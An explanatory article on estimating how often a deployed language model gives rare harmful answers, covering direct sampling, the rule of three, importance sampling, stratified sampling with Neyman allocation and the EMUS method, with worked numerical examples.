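# Stratified sampling of prompts to estimate how often a deployed language model fails

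## What is a tail failure rate, and why does random sampling struggle to measure it?

A language model is a computer program that reads a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the answer. Before companies release a model to the public, they test it for harmful answers, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Safety training has made these answers uncommon but has not eliminated them. Statisticians call very unlikely outcomes the tail, so a tail failure rate is the probability of a harmful answer when that probability is tiny, such as one in a hundred thousand prompts, one in a million, or less.

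Rates this small matter because people send deployed models so many messages. In July 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that ChatGPT received more than 2.5 billion messages a day. *ChatGPT يتلقى 3 مليارات رسالة يومياً* (2026), from the Jordanian news site Khaberni, relays a more recent figure of about 3 billion from a New York Post report. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 3,000 times a day.

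Rare failures also occur in smaller services, but they take longer to appear. If a service answers a million prompts a day and fails on one in a million, it produces an average of one harmful answer a day. The chance of at least one is about 63 percent on any given day and more than 99.9 percent over a week. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that large-scale use can turn improbable events into eventual certainties in this way.

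### An average over two kinds of chance

A deployment has two sources of randomness, and the first is the prompt. Users send some prompts constantly and others only once, and the deployment distribution π gives each possible prompt x its probability π(x). A prompt here means everything the model reads before it answers, including any earlier conversation.

The second is the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, and it usually picks each token at random from a list of candidates with computed probabilities. The same prompt can therefore get a refusal on Monday and a harmful answer on Tuesday. Write M(y | x) for the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, and let h(x, y) equal 1 if that answer counts as a failure and 0 if it does not. The failure probability of a single prompt is then

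r(x) = Σ M(y | x) h(x, y), summed over all answers y,

and the failure rate of the whole deployment is the average of r over the prompts that users send:

p = Σ π(x) r(x), summed over all prompts x.

Models with the same p can fail in very different ways. If p = 10⁻⁶, every prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of failing, or the only failures might come from one kind of prompt that makes up a millionth of the traffic and fails every time. An engineer would repair these two cases differently, and in the second, anyone who knows which kind of prompt fails can find failures easily by sampling it directly.

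Both kinds of chance are large in practice. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 plainly harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B always took its most probable next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful answer, so the single test per request had missed nearly all of them. Rewording a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could also change its failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise value of r(x) for one wording is of little use for estimating p.

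### What counts as a failure, and per what

A harm judge computes the function h. The judge can be a person, a written rule or, most often at scale, another language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict. Angell and colleagues used a judge model that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted a score of 0.75 or more as harmful. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) uses a much broader definition, counting any answer that the judge does not label safe and coherent as a failure, including gibberish. The two definitions would give the same model different failure rates, so a value of p means little unless the judge is also specified. Judges also make mistakes, and when real failures are this rare, even occasional false alarms can outnumber them.

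It matters just as much whether the rate is per message, per conversation or per user. Suppose each message has a failure probability of p = 10⁻⁶, independent of the others. A conversation in which the model answers k messages then contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which is very close to kp while kp is small. For twenty-message conversations, that is one in 50,000. OpenAI's 2025 figures of 2.5 billion daily messages from over half a billion people imply roughly five messages per person per day, or about 1,800 a year. At that rate, about one user in 550 would encounter a failure within a year. Usage varies widely around this average, since OpenAI reported in mid-2026 that people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up.

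But failures may not be independent. A user who gets one harmful answer may continue and get nine more in the same conversation. If failures cluster in tens like this, the same rate per message means that only about a tenth as many conversations contain a failure as the formula predicts. A regulator who wants to know how many people a service harms would need the rate per user, while an engineer comparing two versions of a model would probably want the rate per message, which is what p means from here on.

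### The cost of plain random sampling

The obvious way to estimate p is to draw N prompts at random from the deployment distribution π, have the model answer each one once, have the judge mark every answer, and divide the number of failures by N. This is called direct Monte Carlo sampling. Its estimate is unbiased (right on average at any sample size) and consistent (it converges to the true value as N grows).

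Neither property guarantees a useful answer at an affordable N. With N independent trials, the standard error of the estimate (its typical distance from the truth) is √(p(1 − p)/N). For a rare event the more telling quantity is the relative error, the error divided by p itself. Being off by one in 100,000 is excellent when the true rate is 10 percent and hopeless when it is one in a million. Dividing by p, and dropping the factor 1 − p because it is almost exactly 1, gives

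relative error ≈ 1/√(Np).

The product Np is the expected number of failures. Precision therefore depends on how many failures turn up, and the harmless answers add almost nothing to it. A relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 failures, and halving that error takes four times as many. At p = 10⁻⁶, finding 100 failures means sampling about 10⁸ prompts, then generating and judging an answer to each.

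Accepting a larger relative error reduces the number of samples needed only somewhat. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, suggest on the order of 10⁶ samples for an event of probability 10⁻⁵. That many samples would contain about ten failures, which gives a relative error of about 30 percent.

With far too few trials, each estimate is either zero or much too high, even though the average over many tests would equal the true rate. Suppose that p is 10⁻⁶ and the evaluator runs 100,000 trials. About nine times in ten, the evaluator finds no failures and estimates the rate as zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least ten times too high.

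The largest companies have enough prompts for 10⁸ trials, since a hundred million messages is about 4 percent of one day's ChatGPT traffic on the 2025 count. The expense is in generating and judging new answers. At an assumed tenth of a cent per trial, the test would cost $100,000 for each version of the model, which a large laboratory could afford. At p = 10⁻⁸, the same precision would cost $10 million. A smaller company may not have a hundred million prompts.

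Current practice falls well short of these numbers. In OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method, a new model writes the next answer in conversations recorded from an earlier model. OpenAI says that, in its experiments, the method cannot be expected to measure behaviours that occur less often than once in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times.

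A test often finds no failures, but the result can still be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance that N independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ, or nearly e⁻ᴺᵖ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives Np ≈ 2.996. So after N trials without a failure, the evaluator can put a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/N on the rate, which is known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5 percent.

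Ten thousand clean answers are thus consistent with a failure rate as high as 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claim that p is below one in a million takes three million clean answers. A model whose rate is only slightly below one in a million will usually fail this test, because it has roughly a 95 percent chance of producing at least one failure in three million trials. One failure raises the upper limit on p from 3/N to about 4.7/N.

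These formulas all assume independent trials. Broadwater models repeated answers to a prompt as independent, but treats this as an approximation and warns that correlated answers would make the stated uncertainty too small.

Another mistake is to treat repeated answers to the same prompt as independent draws from π. Asking a thousand prompts a thousand times each yields a million answers, but only a thousand draws. If all of a model's failures come from a kind of prompt that makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts in the traffic, a sample of a thousand has about a 90 percent chance of containing none of that kind. If it contains none, repeating its prompts will never reveal the problem. Applying the rule of three to the million failure-free answers would give an upper limit of 3 failures per million, but if the missing kind of prompt always fails, the true rate is 100 per million.

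### Drawing failures more often

Two long-established techniques avoid wasting nearly every trial on harmless answers. Importance sampling changes the distribution from which the evaluator draws. Let P(x, y) = π(x) M(y | x) be the true probability of a prompt and its answer together, and let q(x, y) be a different distribution, the proposal, under which failures are common. The evaluator draws N pairs from q, and each failure then counts for its ratio P/q instead of for 1:

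estimate of p = (1/N) Σ [P(xᵢ, yᵢ) / q(xᵢ, yᵢ)] h(xᵢ, yᵢ).

Suppose that p is one in a million, that a tenth of the draws from q are failures, and that every failure is 100,000 times more probable under q than under P. A thousand draws then yield about 100 failures, each with a weight of 10⁻⁵, and the estimate is near 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of roughly 10 percent. Direct sampling needs 10⁸ trials to reach the same precision. Real proposals never give every failure the same weight, and if the weights vary widely, a few draws dominate the sum and the error grows. If q gives no probability to some kind of failure that P allows, the estimate omits that kind without any warning. With the prompt held fixed, Angell and colleagues matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, a real saving but far smaller than the 100,000-fold one in this idealised example.

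To calculate the weights, the evaluator must be able to compute P for any pair that comes up. This requires an explicit density, which is a formula that gives the probability of any item, at least up to a constant factor. Answers have one, because a language model computes the probability of each next token, and the product of those probabilities along the answer is M(y | x). Anyone with access to the token probabilities can calculate it. If the prompt is fixed, π cancels out of the ratio and nothing more is needed. If the prompt varies too, the ratio also contains π(x), the probability that some user will send exactly this text.

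Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, asks for slightly less. It produces a sample by wandering. From the current prompt x, the algorithm proposes a small change, perhaps one word replaced by another, which gives a new prompt x′. Let f be the target density up to an unknown constant, and let g(x′ | x) be the probability of proposing x′ from x. In the standard version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the chain moves to x′ with probability

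min{1, [f(x′) g(x | x′)] / [f(x) g(x′ | x)]}

and otherwise stays where it is, counting x once more. If the proposals are symmetric, so that each change is as likely as its reverse, the g terms cancel. The chain then always accepts a more probable prompt, and it accepts one half as probable half the time. Given proposals that can eventually reach every prompt, the chain in the long run visits each one in proportion to f. Only the ratio f(x′)/f(x) enters the rule, so any constant factor cancels, and knowing the density up to a constant is enough. This is a great convenience, because finding the constant would mean adding up f over every possible prompt. The price is that neighbouring states resemble each other, so a thousand steps carry less information than a thousand independent draws, and a chain can spend a very long time in one region before it finds another.

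Running MCMC with π as its target would not make failures more frequent, because failures would occur in the chain at the same rate p as in direct sampling. MCMC becomes useful when the evaluator restricts the chain to a chosen group of prompts, or weights it towards one, to study at length prompts that are rare in ordinary traffic. Stratified sampling also works group by group. The evaluator measures the failure rate separately in each stratum, then averages the rates, weighting each by its stratum's share of the traffic. If failures are concentrated in a few small strata, the evaluator can run most of the trials there. Can stratified sampling measure p with few trials, and what must the evaluator know about the prompts to do it?

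## How does stratified sampling turn group rates into one overall rate?

Stratified sampling can estimate the overall failure rate p with fewer trials than random sampling, but only if the evaluator knows what share of the traffic falls in each stratum and can sample prompts within each stratum in proportion to how often users send them. How many trials it saves depends on how failures are spread across the strata and how the evaluator divides trials among the strata.

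Divide all possible prompts into K strata that do not overlap and that together cover everything. The weight of stratum k is the probability that a prompt from the deployment distribution falls in it:

Wₖ = Σ π(x), summed over the prompts in stratum k.

The weights add up to 1. The failure rate of the stratum, pₖ, is the average of r(x) over its prompts, each counted in proportion to π(x). Sorting the terms in the sum for p by stratum then gives

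p = Σ Wₖ pₖ, summed over all strata.

This equation is exact. To use it, the evaluator draws nₖ prompts from each stratum, has the model answer each one once, counts the failures sₖ, and puts the observed rate in place of the true one:

estimate of p = Σ Wₖ sₖ / nₖ.

This estimate is unbiased. A draw from stratum k yields prompt x with probability π(x)/Wₖ, and the answer then fails with probability r(x). Summing over the stratum's prompts gives the chance that a trial fails, Σ π(x) r(x)/Wₖ, which is pₖ, so sₖ/nₖ equals pₖ on average. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so the whole estimate averages Σ Wₖ pₖ = p.

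The proof holds for any number of trials per stratum, provided that each stratum gets at least one and the evaluator fixes the numbers in advance. It also holds even if the strata are poorly chosen. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove the same result for a fixed pool of test questions.

The choice of strata and trial numbers does affect the precision. Within a stratum the trials are a plain random sample, so the observed rate has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ. Multiplying the rate by Wₖ multiplies its variance by Wₖ², so

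variance of the estimate = Σ Wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ) / nₖ.

### The best division of trials

The simplest plan is proportional allocation, which assigns nₖ = nWₖ of the n trials to stratum k. The variance is then Σ Wₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/n. The variance of random sampling is larger by Σ Wₖ(pₖ − p)²/n, which is never negative, so proportional allocation cannot do worse. When all the rates are small, their squared differences are even smaller, so the improvement is very small.

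To find the best plan, consider what one more trial achieves. In stratum k it lowers the variance by about Wₖ² pₖ(1 − pₖ)/nₖ². If this amount is larger in one stratum than in another, the evaluator can reduce the total by moving a trial to the first from the second. At the optimum the amount is equal everywhere, which requires

nₖ proportional to Wₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)).

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation. *TS-Neyman* (2026), a paper on adaptive sampling, traces it to work Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. With this allocation, the variance is (Σ Wₖ √(pₖ(1 − pₖ)))²/n, the lowest that the given strata allow.

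For small rates the square root is close to √pₖ, so a stratum that fails 100 times as often as another should get about ten times as many trials relative to its size. If trials cost more in some strata, perhaps because the conversations are long, applying the same argument per dollar means dividing each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per trial.

### An example with two strata

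Suppose that a filter marks 1 percent of the traffic as risky. Risky prompts fail once in 100 and ordinary prompts once in 100,000. The overall rate is

p = 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.01 × 10⁻² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴.

The evaluator can afford 20,000 trials. Random sampling would produce 2.2 failures on average, and about one time in nine it would produce none.

| Method | Ordinary prompts | Risky prompts | Relative error |
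|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | about 19,800 | about 200 | 67% |
| Proportional allocation | 19,800 | 200 | 67% |
| Equal allocation | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30% |
| Neyman allocation | 15,177 | 4,823 | 27% |

Random sampling has about 6.5 times the variance of Neyman allocation and would need about 129,000 trials to match it. Proportional allocation lowers the variance by less than 1 percent compared with random sampling. Almost all of the gain from Neyman allocation comes from testing risky prompts far more often than users send them. The exact number of trials in each group matters little, since an even split does nearly as well.

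The ordinary stratum accounts for three-quarters of the variance behind the 27 percent figure. Under Neyman allocation, the evaluator can expect about 48 failures among the risky prompts but only 0.15 among the ordinary ones. In about 86 percent of such tests, no ordinary prompt fails, and the estimate comes out near 1.0 × 10⁻⁴, slightly too low. When one ordinary prompt does fail, it adds 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ to the estimate.

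An evaluator who sees no failures in the ordinary stratum might enter a failure rate of zero in its variance formula and report an error that is much too small. The rule of three is safer. After 15,177 trials without a failure, it shows that the ordinary rate could still be as high as 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, nearly twice the true rate for the whole deployment. Stratification lets the evaluator measure the risky traffic with few trials, but showing that the other 99 percent is safe still takes many.

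This also explains why the gain is only a factor of 6.5. If ordinary prompts never failed, the evaluator could use every trial on risky prompts, and the variance would be about 100 times lower than with random sampling. In the example, ordinary prompts produce 9 percent of the failures, which is enough to remove most of that advantage.

The same ratio holds for rarer failures. If both rates are 100 times lower, p is about 1.1 in a million. Estimating p with a relative error of 10 percent then takes about 91 million random trials or 14 million stratified ones. At a tenth of a cent per trial, stratifying cuts the cost from $91,000 to $14,000.

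### Choosing strata that differ

When every stratum has the same failure rate, Neyman allocation is the same as proportional allocation, and neither improves on random sampling. If two topics each make up half of the traffic and one fails three times as often as the other, the best allocation lowers the variance by only 7 percent. With a hundredfold difference, it lowers the variance by 40 percent, and even if one topic never failed, the variance would only halve. Large gains require a small stratum that contains most of the failures.

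Topic labels such as medicine, law or programming may not be a good basis for the strata, since prompts on a single topic can carry very different risks, as Angell and colleagues' reworded requests did. A score that predicts failure, perhaps from a smaller model that reads each prompt first, is more promising. Mistakes in the score make the strata less useful, but they do not bias the estimate if the evaluator uses the right weight for each stratum the score produces.

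Software engineers worked on a similar problem long before language models. They call the deployment distribution the operational profile, and checking by hand whether each run of a program had met its requirements took them a lot of work. In *Partition testing, stratified sampling, and cluster analysis*, Podgurski and Yang (1993) proposed grouping the runs. Podgurski, Masri and colleagues (1999) developed the idea in *Estimation of software reliability by stratified sampling*. They captured runs from real use, recorded which parts of the program each run had executed, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar runs into strata. Their experiments suggested that this could considerably reduce the number of runs that people had to check.

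*Finding failures by cluster analysis of execution profiles*, a 2001 follow-up from Podgurski's group, reports that selecting runs from such clusters also found failures more effectively than random selection. This result is about finding failures, not measuring how often they occur.

In *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024), Fogliato, Patil and colleagues used stratified sampling to estimate the accuracy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on a public collection of image classification tasks. They divided each task's images into ten strata. Grouping images by the predicted chance that CLIP would classify them correctly generally gave more precise estimates than grouping images that CLIP represented similarly. Using predictions from a larger version of CLIP made the estimates more precise still.

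The gain varied widely between datasets. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, stratified sampling needed about a tenth as many labelled images as random sampling for the same precision. On a set of car photographs, it needed about a fifth as many. On frames from a simulated environment, it needed just as many as random sampling, because the predictions there hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

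Fogliato and colleagues recommend proportional allocation as the default. It works well for measuring ordinary accuracy, where a model may be right on nearly every image in one stratum and wrong on most in another. But when failures are as rare as one in 10,000, proportional allocation adds almost no precision. An evaluator looking for rare failures has to guess in advance which strata are risky and oversample them.

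Results on language models come mostly from tasks with frequent errors. Liu, Liu and colleagues sorted benchmark questions by how much a smaller model's ten answers to each question varied in meaning, then estimated a larger model's score. On a benchmark of 3,000 academic questions, the mean squared error was 91 percent of random sampling's with proportional allocation, 83 percent with Neyman allocation when the spreads were known perfectly, and 84 percent with their practical approximation. Across four benchmarks, the approximation needed 15 to 28 percent fewer labels than random sampling.

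These savings are small partly because the errors are common. For any failure rate between 10 and 90 percent, √(p(1 − p)) lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so even strata with very different failure rates should get similar numbers of trials relative to their size. In the two-stratum example, where failures are rare, it is about 0.003 for ordinary prompts and 0.1 for risky ones. When failures are rare, a good allocation can improve the estimate much more, and a bad one can make it much worse.

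### Allocating trials before the rates are known

Neyman allocation depends on the failure rates that the test is supposed to measure. *Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* (2021) describes the formula as hard to use in practice for this reason. The evaluator has to guess the rates, and an overconfident guess can be worse than no guess at all.

Suppose the evaluator in the example believes ordinary prompts fail once in a billion, when they actually fail once in 100,000. The formula then gives ordinary prompts only about 610 of the 20,000 trials. The estimate is still unbiased, but its relative error is 116 percent, compared with 67 percent for random sampling. In most tests the evaluator would see no failures on ordinary prompts and would have no reason to doubt the guess.

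Fogliato and colleagues observed this kind of mistake on one image dataset, where Neyman allocation gave too few labels to images that CLIP was confident about, even though CLIP's accuracy on those images varied considerably. On some tasks, Neyman allocation gave less precise estimates than random sampling. It became reliable when they used the larger model's predictions and first calibrated them, adjusting the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

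In *Adaptive Probabilistic Operational Testing for Large Language Models Evaluation*, Asgari, Guerriero and colleagues (2025) tested how well DistilBERT, a small language model, classified reviews as positive or negative. With 200 trials and strata based on the model's confidence, stratified sampling found 70 to 79 errors per dataset, while random sampling found 17 to 22. But random sampling gave better estimates of the model's accuracy. The most likely explanation is that stratified sampling concentrated on reviews the model was unsure about and left too few trials for the majority, which the model classified confidently.

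*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 17 models fine-tuned to classify code. On one task, detecting pieces of code that do the same thing, random sampling missed the true accuracy by a typical 2.5 percentage points. Neyman allocation missed it by 4.7 points when the strata were based on confidence, and by 1.9 points when they were based on how close an input lay to training examples of other classes. Drawing the strata differently, so that they spread over the whole range of the score used to define them, gave an error of 1.9 to 2.3 points with every score tested.

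A small pilot test can replace the guess, but it reveals little when failures are rare. A pilot with 1,000 trials in each stratum of the example would produce about ten failures on risky prompts and, 99 times in 100, none on ordinary prompts. Putting that zero into Neyman's formula would give ordinary prompts no further trials. Liu, Liu and colleagues guard against this by adding 0.75 to the estimated spread of every stratum. That works when spreads are near 0.4, but adding 0.75 to spreads of 0.003 and 0.1 would make them nearly equal, so the allocation would again be nearly proportional.

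The algorithm in *TS-Neyman* repeatedly draws a plausible spread for each stratum, given the results so far, and assigns the next trial to the stratum where that draw implies it would reduce variance most. A stratum with few trials still has a wide range of plausible spreads, so it continues to get some trials. When earlier results affect how many trials each stratum gets later, the short proof that the estimate is unbiased no longer applies. To keep that proof valid, an evaluator can use a pilot only to choose the allocation and then compute the estimate from fresh trials.

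With only a few strata, equal allocation is a reasonable fallback. *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources* (2016) reports that it can have a higher variance than random sampling, though it worked fairly well in that paper's experiments. With K strata, the variance is at most K times that of random sampling, so with two strata it can at most double. In the example, equal allocation cuts the variance to a fifth without any knowledge of the rates.

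### Errors in the weights

Each stratum contributes Wₖpₖ, its weight times its failure rate, to the overall rate, so overstating its weight by 50 percent overstates its contribution by 50 percent. More trials can restore the precision lost to a poor allocation of trials across strata, but they can't remove the bias from a wrong weight, and they make the evaluator more certain of the wrong number.

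The weights of small, risky strata need the most care. If risky prompts make up 1 percent of the traffic and the evaluator assumes 2 percent, the estimate in the example centres on 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is 91 percent too high. A one-point error would hardly matter for a stratum that held half of the traffic and failed at an average rate. The variance formula does not include this error, because it treats the weights as known.

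Weights also change as people use the model differently. If the share of risky prompts doubles, p nearly doubles even though the model is the same. Stratification has an advantage over a single random sample here because the evaluator can update p by combining the old group rates with the new weights, without running another trial. This is valid only if the mix of prompts inside each stratum has stayed the same.

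That mix matters in the original test too. The proof depends on the evaluator drawing each prompt x in stratum k with probability π(x)/Wₖ. If the evaluator instead fills the risky stratum with prompts that a safety team wrote, the test measures how often the model fails on those prompts. Users may send milder or stranger ones, and correct weights would not remove the resulting bias.

*Rare event simulation for electronic circuit design* says that stratified sampling gives "very impressive results" when the strata and their weights are well known. A circuit designer can often learn these from a mathematical model of how the components vary. For prompts, the evaluator can estimate the weights by counting how many messages in a traffic log fall in each stratum. EMUS calculates its weights from the overlaps between its windows.

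## How does EMUS work out the weights from the samples themselves?

The eigenvector method for umbrella sampling (EMUS) comes from computational chemistry, where researchers simulate molecules to learn how probable their different shapes are. The rare shapes are often the important ones. To change from one stable shape to another, a molecule has to pass through rare, strained shapes, and their probability largely determines how fast the change happens.

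A plain simulation is as inefficient here as random sampling is for rare failures. It changes the molecule in small random steps and visits each shape in proportion to its probability, so it spends nearly all its time on common shapes. In an example from lecture notes at the University of California, Santa Barbara, states near an energy barrier are rarer by a factor of about 22,000, and a simulation would probably record no visits to them.

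Two chemists, Torrie and Valleau, developed a remedy called umbrella sampling. Their paper, *Nonphysical Sampling Distributions in Monte Carlo Free-Energy Estimation* (1977), describes sampling from artificial distributions instead of the natural one. In the version that became standard, the chemist picks a coordinate (also called a collective variable), which is a number, such as an angle or a distance, that tracks the molecule's change of shape. The chemist then covers its range with overlapping windows and runs a separate simulation in each. In each simulation, an artificial force, like a spring, pulls the molecule towards the centre of the window.

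Kumar, Bouzida and colleagues (1992), in *The Weighted Histogram Analysis Method for Free-Energy Calculations on Biomolecules*, used an artificial force of this kind on deoxyadenosine, a building block of DNA whose sugar ring can pucker in several ways. Their simulation without the force gave very poor statistics for one rare pucker, and adding the force made the simulation visit that pucker more often.

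But each separate simulation shows only how probable the states in its window are relative to one another, not how probable the window is as a whole. According to Thiede, Van Koten and colleagues (2016), in *Eigenvector method for umbrella sampling enables error analysis*, chemists at first worked this out by hand. For every window, they plotted a curve of free energy, a logarithmic measure of how rare each state is, then shifted the curves up or down until the ends met. Mezei (1987), in *Adaptive Umbrella Sampling*, studied this matching problem in detail and offered a procedure that needed less human intervention. EMUS, which Thiede and colleagues introduced, turns the matching into a standard linear algebra problem.

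### Deriving the weights

Let x be a state, such as the shape of a molecule or the text of a prompt, and let π(x) be its probability. EMUS estimates the average of some quantity g(x) over π, written π[g]. If x is a prompt and g(x) is its failure probability r(x), then π[g] is the failure rate p.

The user chooses L windows, each with a bias function ψᵢ that is never negative. The simplest bias function equals 1 inside the window and 0 outside. Chemists usually prefer a bell curve along the coordinate, which is what the spring produces. Either way, the simulation in window i draws states from the biased distribution

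πᵢ(x) = ψᵢ(x) π(x) / Zᵢ, where Zᵢ = Σ ψᵢ(x) π(x), summed over all states x.

Dividing by Zᵢ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Zᵢ is also the unknown weight of the window. When the bias function is 1 inside the window and 0 outside, Zᵢ is the probability that a state drawn from π falls in the window, so it corresponds to the stratum weight Wₖ. Unlike the stratum weights, the Zᵢ can add up to more than 1, because a state in two windows counts towards both.

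EMUS corrects for this double counting by dividing g by the sum of the bias functions:

g*(x) = g(x) / Σ ψₖ(x), summed over all windows k.

For this to work, every state must lie in at least one window, or the denominator would be zero. Write Eᵢ[g*] for the average of g* over the biased distribution πᵢ. Then

π[g] = Σ Zᵢ Eᵢ[g*], summed over all windows i.

This holds because, in each term of the sum, the Zᵢ outside the average cancels the Zᵢ in the definition of πᵢ, which leaves the sum of g*(x) ψᵢ(x) π(x) over all states. Adding the terms for all the windows multiplies g*(x) by the sum of the bias functions, which turns it back into g(x).

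The formula has the same form as p = Σ Wₖ pₖ, and the simulations can estimate every Eᵢ[g*]. Only the weights are missing. The crucial step is to apply the formula to the bias functions themselves. By definition, the average of ψⱼ over π is Zⱼ, so putting ψⱼ in place of g gives

Zⱼ = Σ Zᵢ Fᵢⱼ, summed over all windows i, where Fᵢⱼ = Eᵢ[ψⱼ*].

The numbers Fᵢⱼ form the overlap matrix F. If the bias functions are all 0 or 1, a state drawn in window i adds to Fᵢⱼ only if it also lies in window j. It then adds 1 divided by the number of windows that contain it. Each state contributes a total of 1 across the row, so every row of F adds up to 1. We can measure every entry from the simulations.

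The equation still holds if every Zᵢ doubles, so it determines only the ratios between the weights. EMUS rescales them to add up to 1 and calls the result z. In matrix form the equation is then

zF = z.

A vector that comes out of a matrix multiplication unchanged is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1, which is where the method gets its name.

One more substitution deals with the missing scale. Putting the constant 1 in place of g gives an average of exactly 1, because probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for π[g] by the formula for this constant cancels the scale:

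π[g] = Σ zᵢ Eᵢ[g*] / Σ zᵢ Eᵢ[1*].

Dinner, Thiede and colleagues (2017), in *Stratification as a general variance reduction method for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, set out the procedure as follows:

1. Run a simulation in each window i to draw Nᵢ states from πᵢ.
2. Average g*, 1* and every ψⱼ* over those states. The averages of the ψⱼ* form row i of the estimated overlap matrix, F̄.
3. Solve zF̄ = z for weights that add up to 1.
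4. Put these weights and averages into the ratio above.

If the bias functions add up to 1 at every state, the starred functions equal the originals and the denominator is 1. The estimate is then the sum, over all windows, of each window's weight times the average of g in that window.

Only the first step, the MCMC simulation in each window, needs π as an explicit density. The other steps use only the values of g and the bias functions at the sampled states.

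EMUS can also be used on systems made of discrete units, as text is. In *Understanding and eliminating spurious modes in variational Monte Carlo using collective variables* (2022), physicists applied it to arrays of spins, each either +1 or −1.

### An example with four cells

Suppose a coordinate sorts all states into four cells with probabilities 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and 0.001. Window 1 covers cells 1 and 2, window 2 covers cells 2 and 3, and window 3 covers cells 3 and 4. Each bias function is 1 inside its window and 0 outside. The evaluator doesn't know the four probabilities but can sample states within each window in proportion to their probabilities, and wants to estimate the probability of cell 4. If a model failed on every prompt in cell 4 and on no others, that probability would be its failure rate.

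Within a window, the cells keep their relative probabilities. Cell 1 is ten times as probable as cell 2, so a draw from window 1 lands in cell 1 with probability 0.9091 and in cell 2 with probability 0.0909. Window 2 has the same ten-to-one split between cells 2 and 3. In window 3 the split is nine to one, so the probabilities are 0.9 for cell 3 and 0.1 for cell 4.

Cells 2 and 3 each lie in two windows. A draw that lands in one of them therefore adds a half to the entry for each of those windows. The entries off the diagonal are

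F₁₂ = 0.0909 / 2 = 0.0455

F₂₁ = 0.9091 / 2 = 0.4545

F₂₃ = 0.0909 / 2 = 0.0455

F₃₂ = 0.9 / 2 = 0.45.

Windows 1 and 3 share no cells, so F₁₃ and F₃₁ are zero. Since each row adds up to 1, the diagonal entries follow:

| Drawn from | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | 0.9545 | 0.0455 | 0 |
| Window 2 | 0.4545 | 0.5 | 0.0455 |
| Window 3 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

A computer would normally solve for the weights, but here it is easy to do by hand. When only neighbouring windows overlap, Thiede and colleagues point out, the ratio of two neighbouring weights is the ratio of the two entries that link them:

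z₂ / z₁ = F₁₂ / F₂₁ = 0.0455 / 0.4545 = 0.1

z₃ / z₂ = F₂₃ / F₃₂ = 0.0455 / 0.45 = 0.101.

The weights are therefore in the ratio 0.99 : 0.099 : 0.010. These are the true probabilities of the three windows, since 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, 0.09 + 0.009 = 0.099 and 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.010. EMUS would divide each by 1.099 to make them add up to 1, but the calculation doesn't need this step because the factor cancels in the final ratio.

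To get the probability of cell 4, let g be 1 in that cell and 0 elsewhere. Cell 4 lies in only one window, so g* equals g. Its average is 0 in windows 1 and 2 and 0.1 in window 3, which makes the top of the ratio 0.010 × 0.1 = 0.001. For the bottom, the averages of 1* are 0.9545, 0.5 and 0.55, and

0.99 × 0.9545 + 0.099 × 0.5 + 0.010 × 0.55 = 0.945 + 0.0495 + 0.0055 = 1.

The estimate is 0.001, as it should be.

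EMUS can estimate a probability of one in a thousand without requiring the evaluator to measure anything nearly that small. The smallest non-zero entry in the matrix is 0.0455, and cell 4 makes up a tenth of window 3. With 1,000 independent draws from each of the three windows, the relative error of the estimate is about 18 percent. If the evaluator instead took all 3,000 draws directly from π, about three would land in cell 4, and the relative error would be 58 percent. Direct sampling would need about 30,000 draws to match EMUS.

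### Why the windows have to overlap

*Functional Estimation of the Marginal Likelihood* (Papaspiliopoulos, Stumpf-Fétizon and Weare, 2026) shows that the overlap matrix also describes a random walk from window to window. Each step from window i draws a state x from πᵢ, then picks window j next with probability ψⱼ*(x). Averaged over x, the chance of going from i to j is Fᵢⱼ, and zᵢ is the long-run share of time the walk spends in window i.

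Traffic between any two windows is equal in both directions, so zᵢFᵢⱼ = zⱼFⱼᵢ. With the example's unscaled weights, 0.99 × 0.0455 and 0.099 × 0.4545 both come to 0.045. This is half the probability of cell 2, the cell that windows 1 and 2 share.

If the walk can get from every window to every other, directly or through other windows, its long-run shares do not depend on where it starts. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, the equation zF = z then has exactly one solution whose entries add up to 1. Dinner and colleagues state the condition in terms of the bias functions. For every way of dividing the windows into two groups, some states with positive probability must belong both to a window in one group and to a window in the other.

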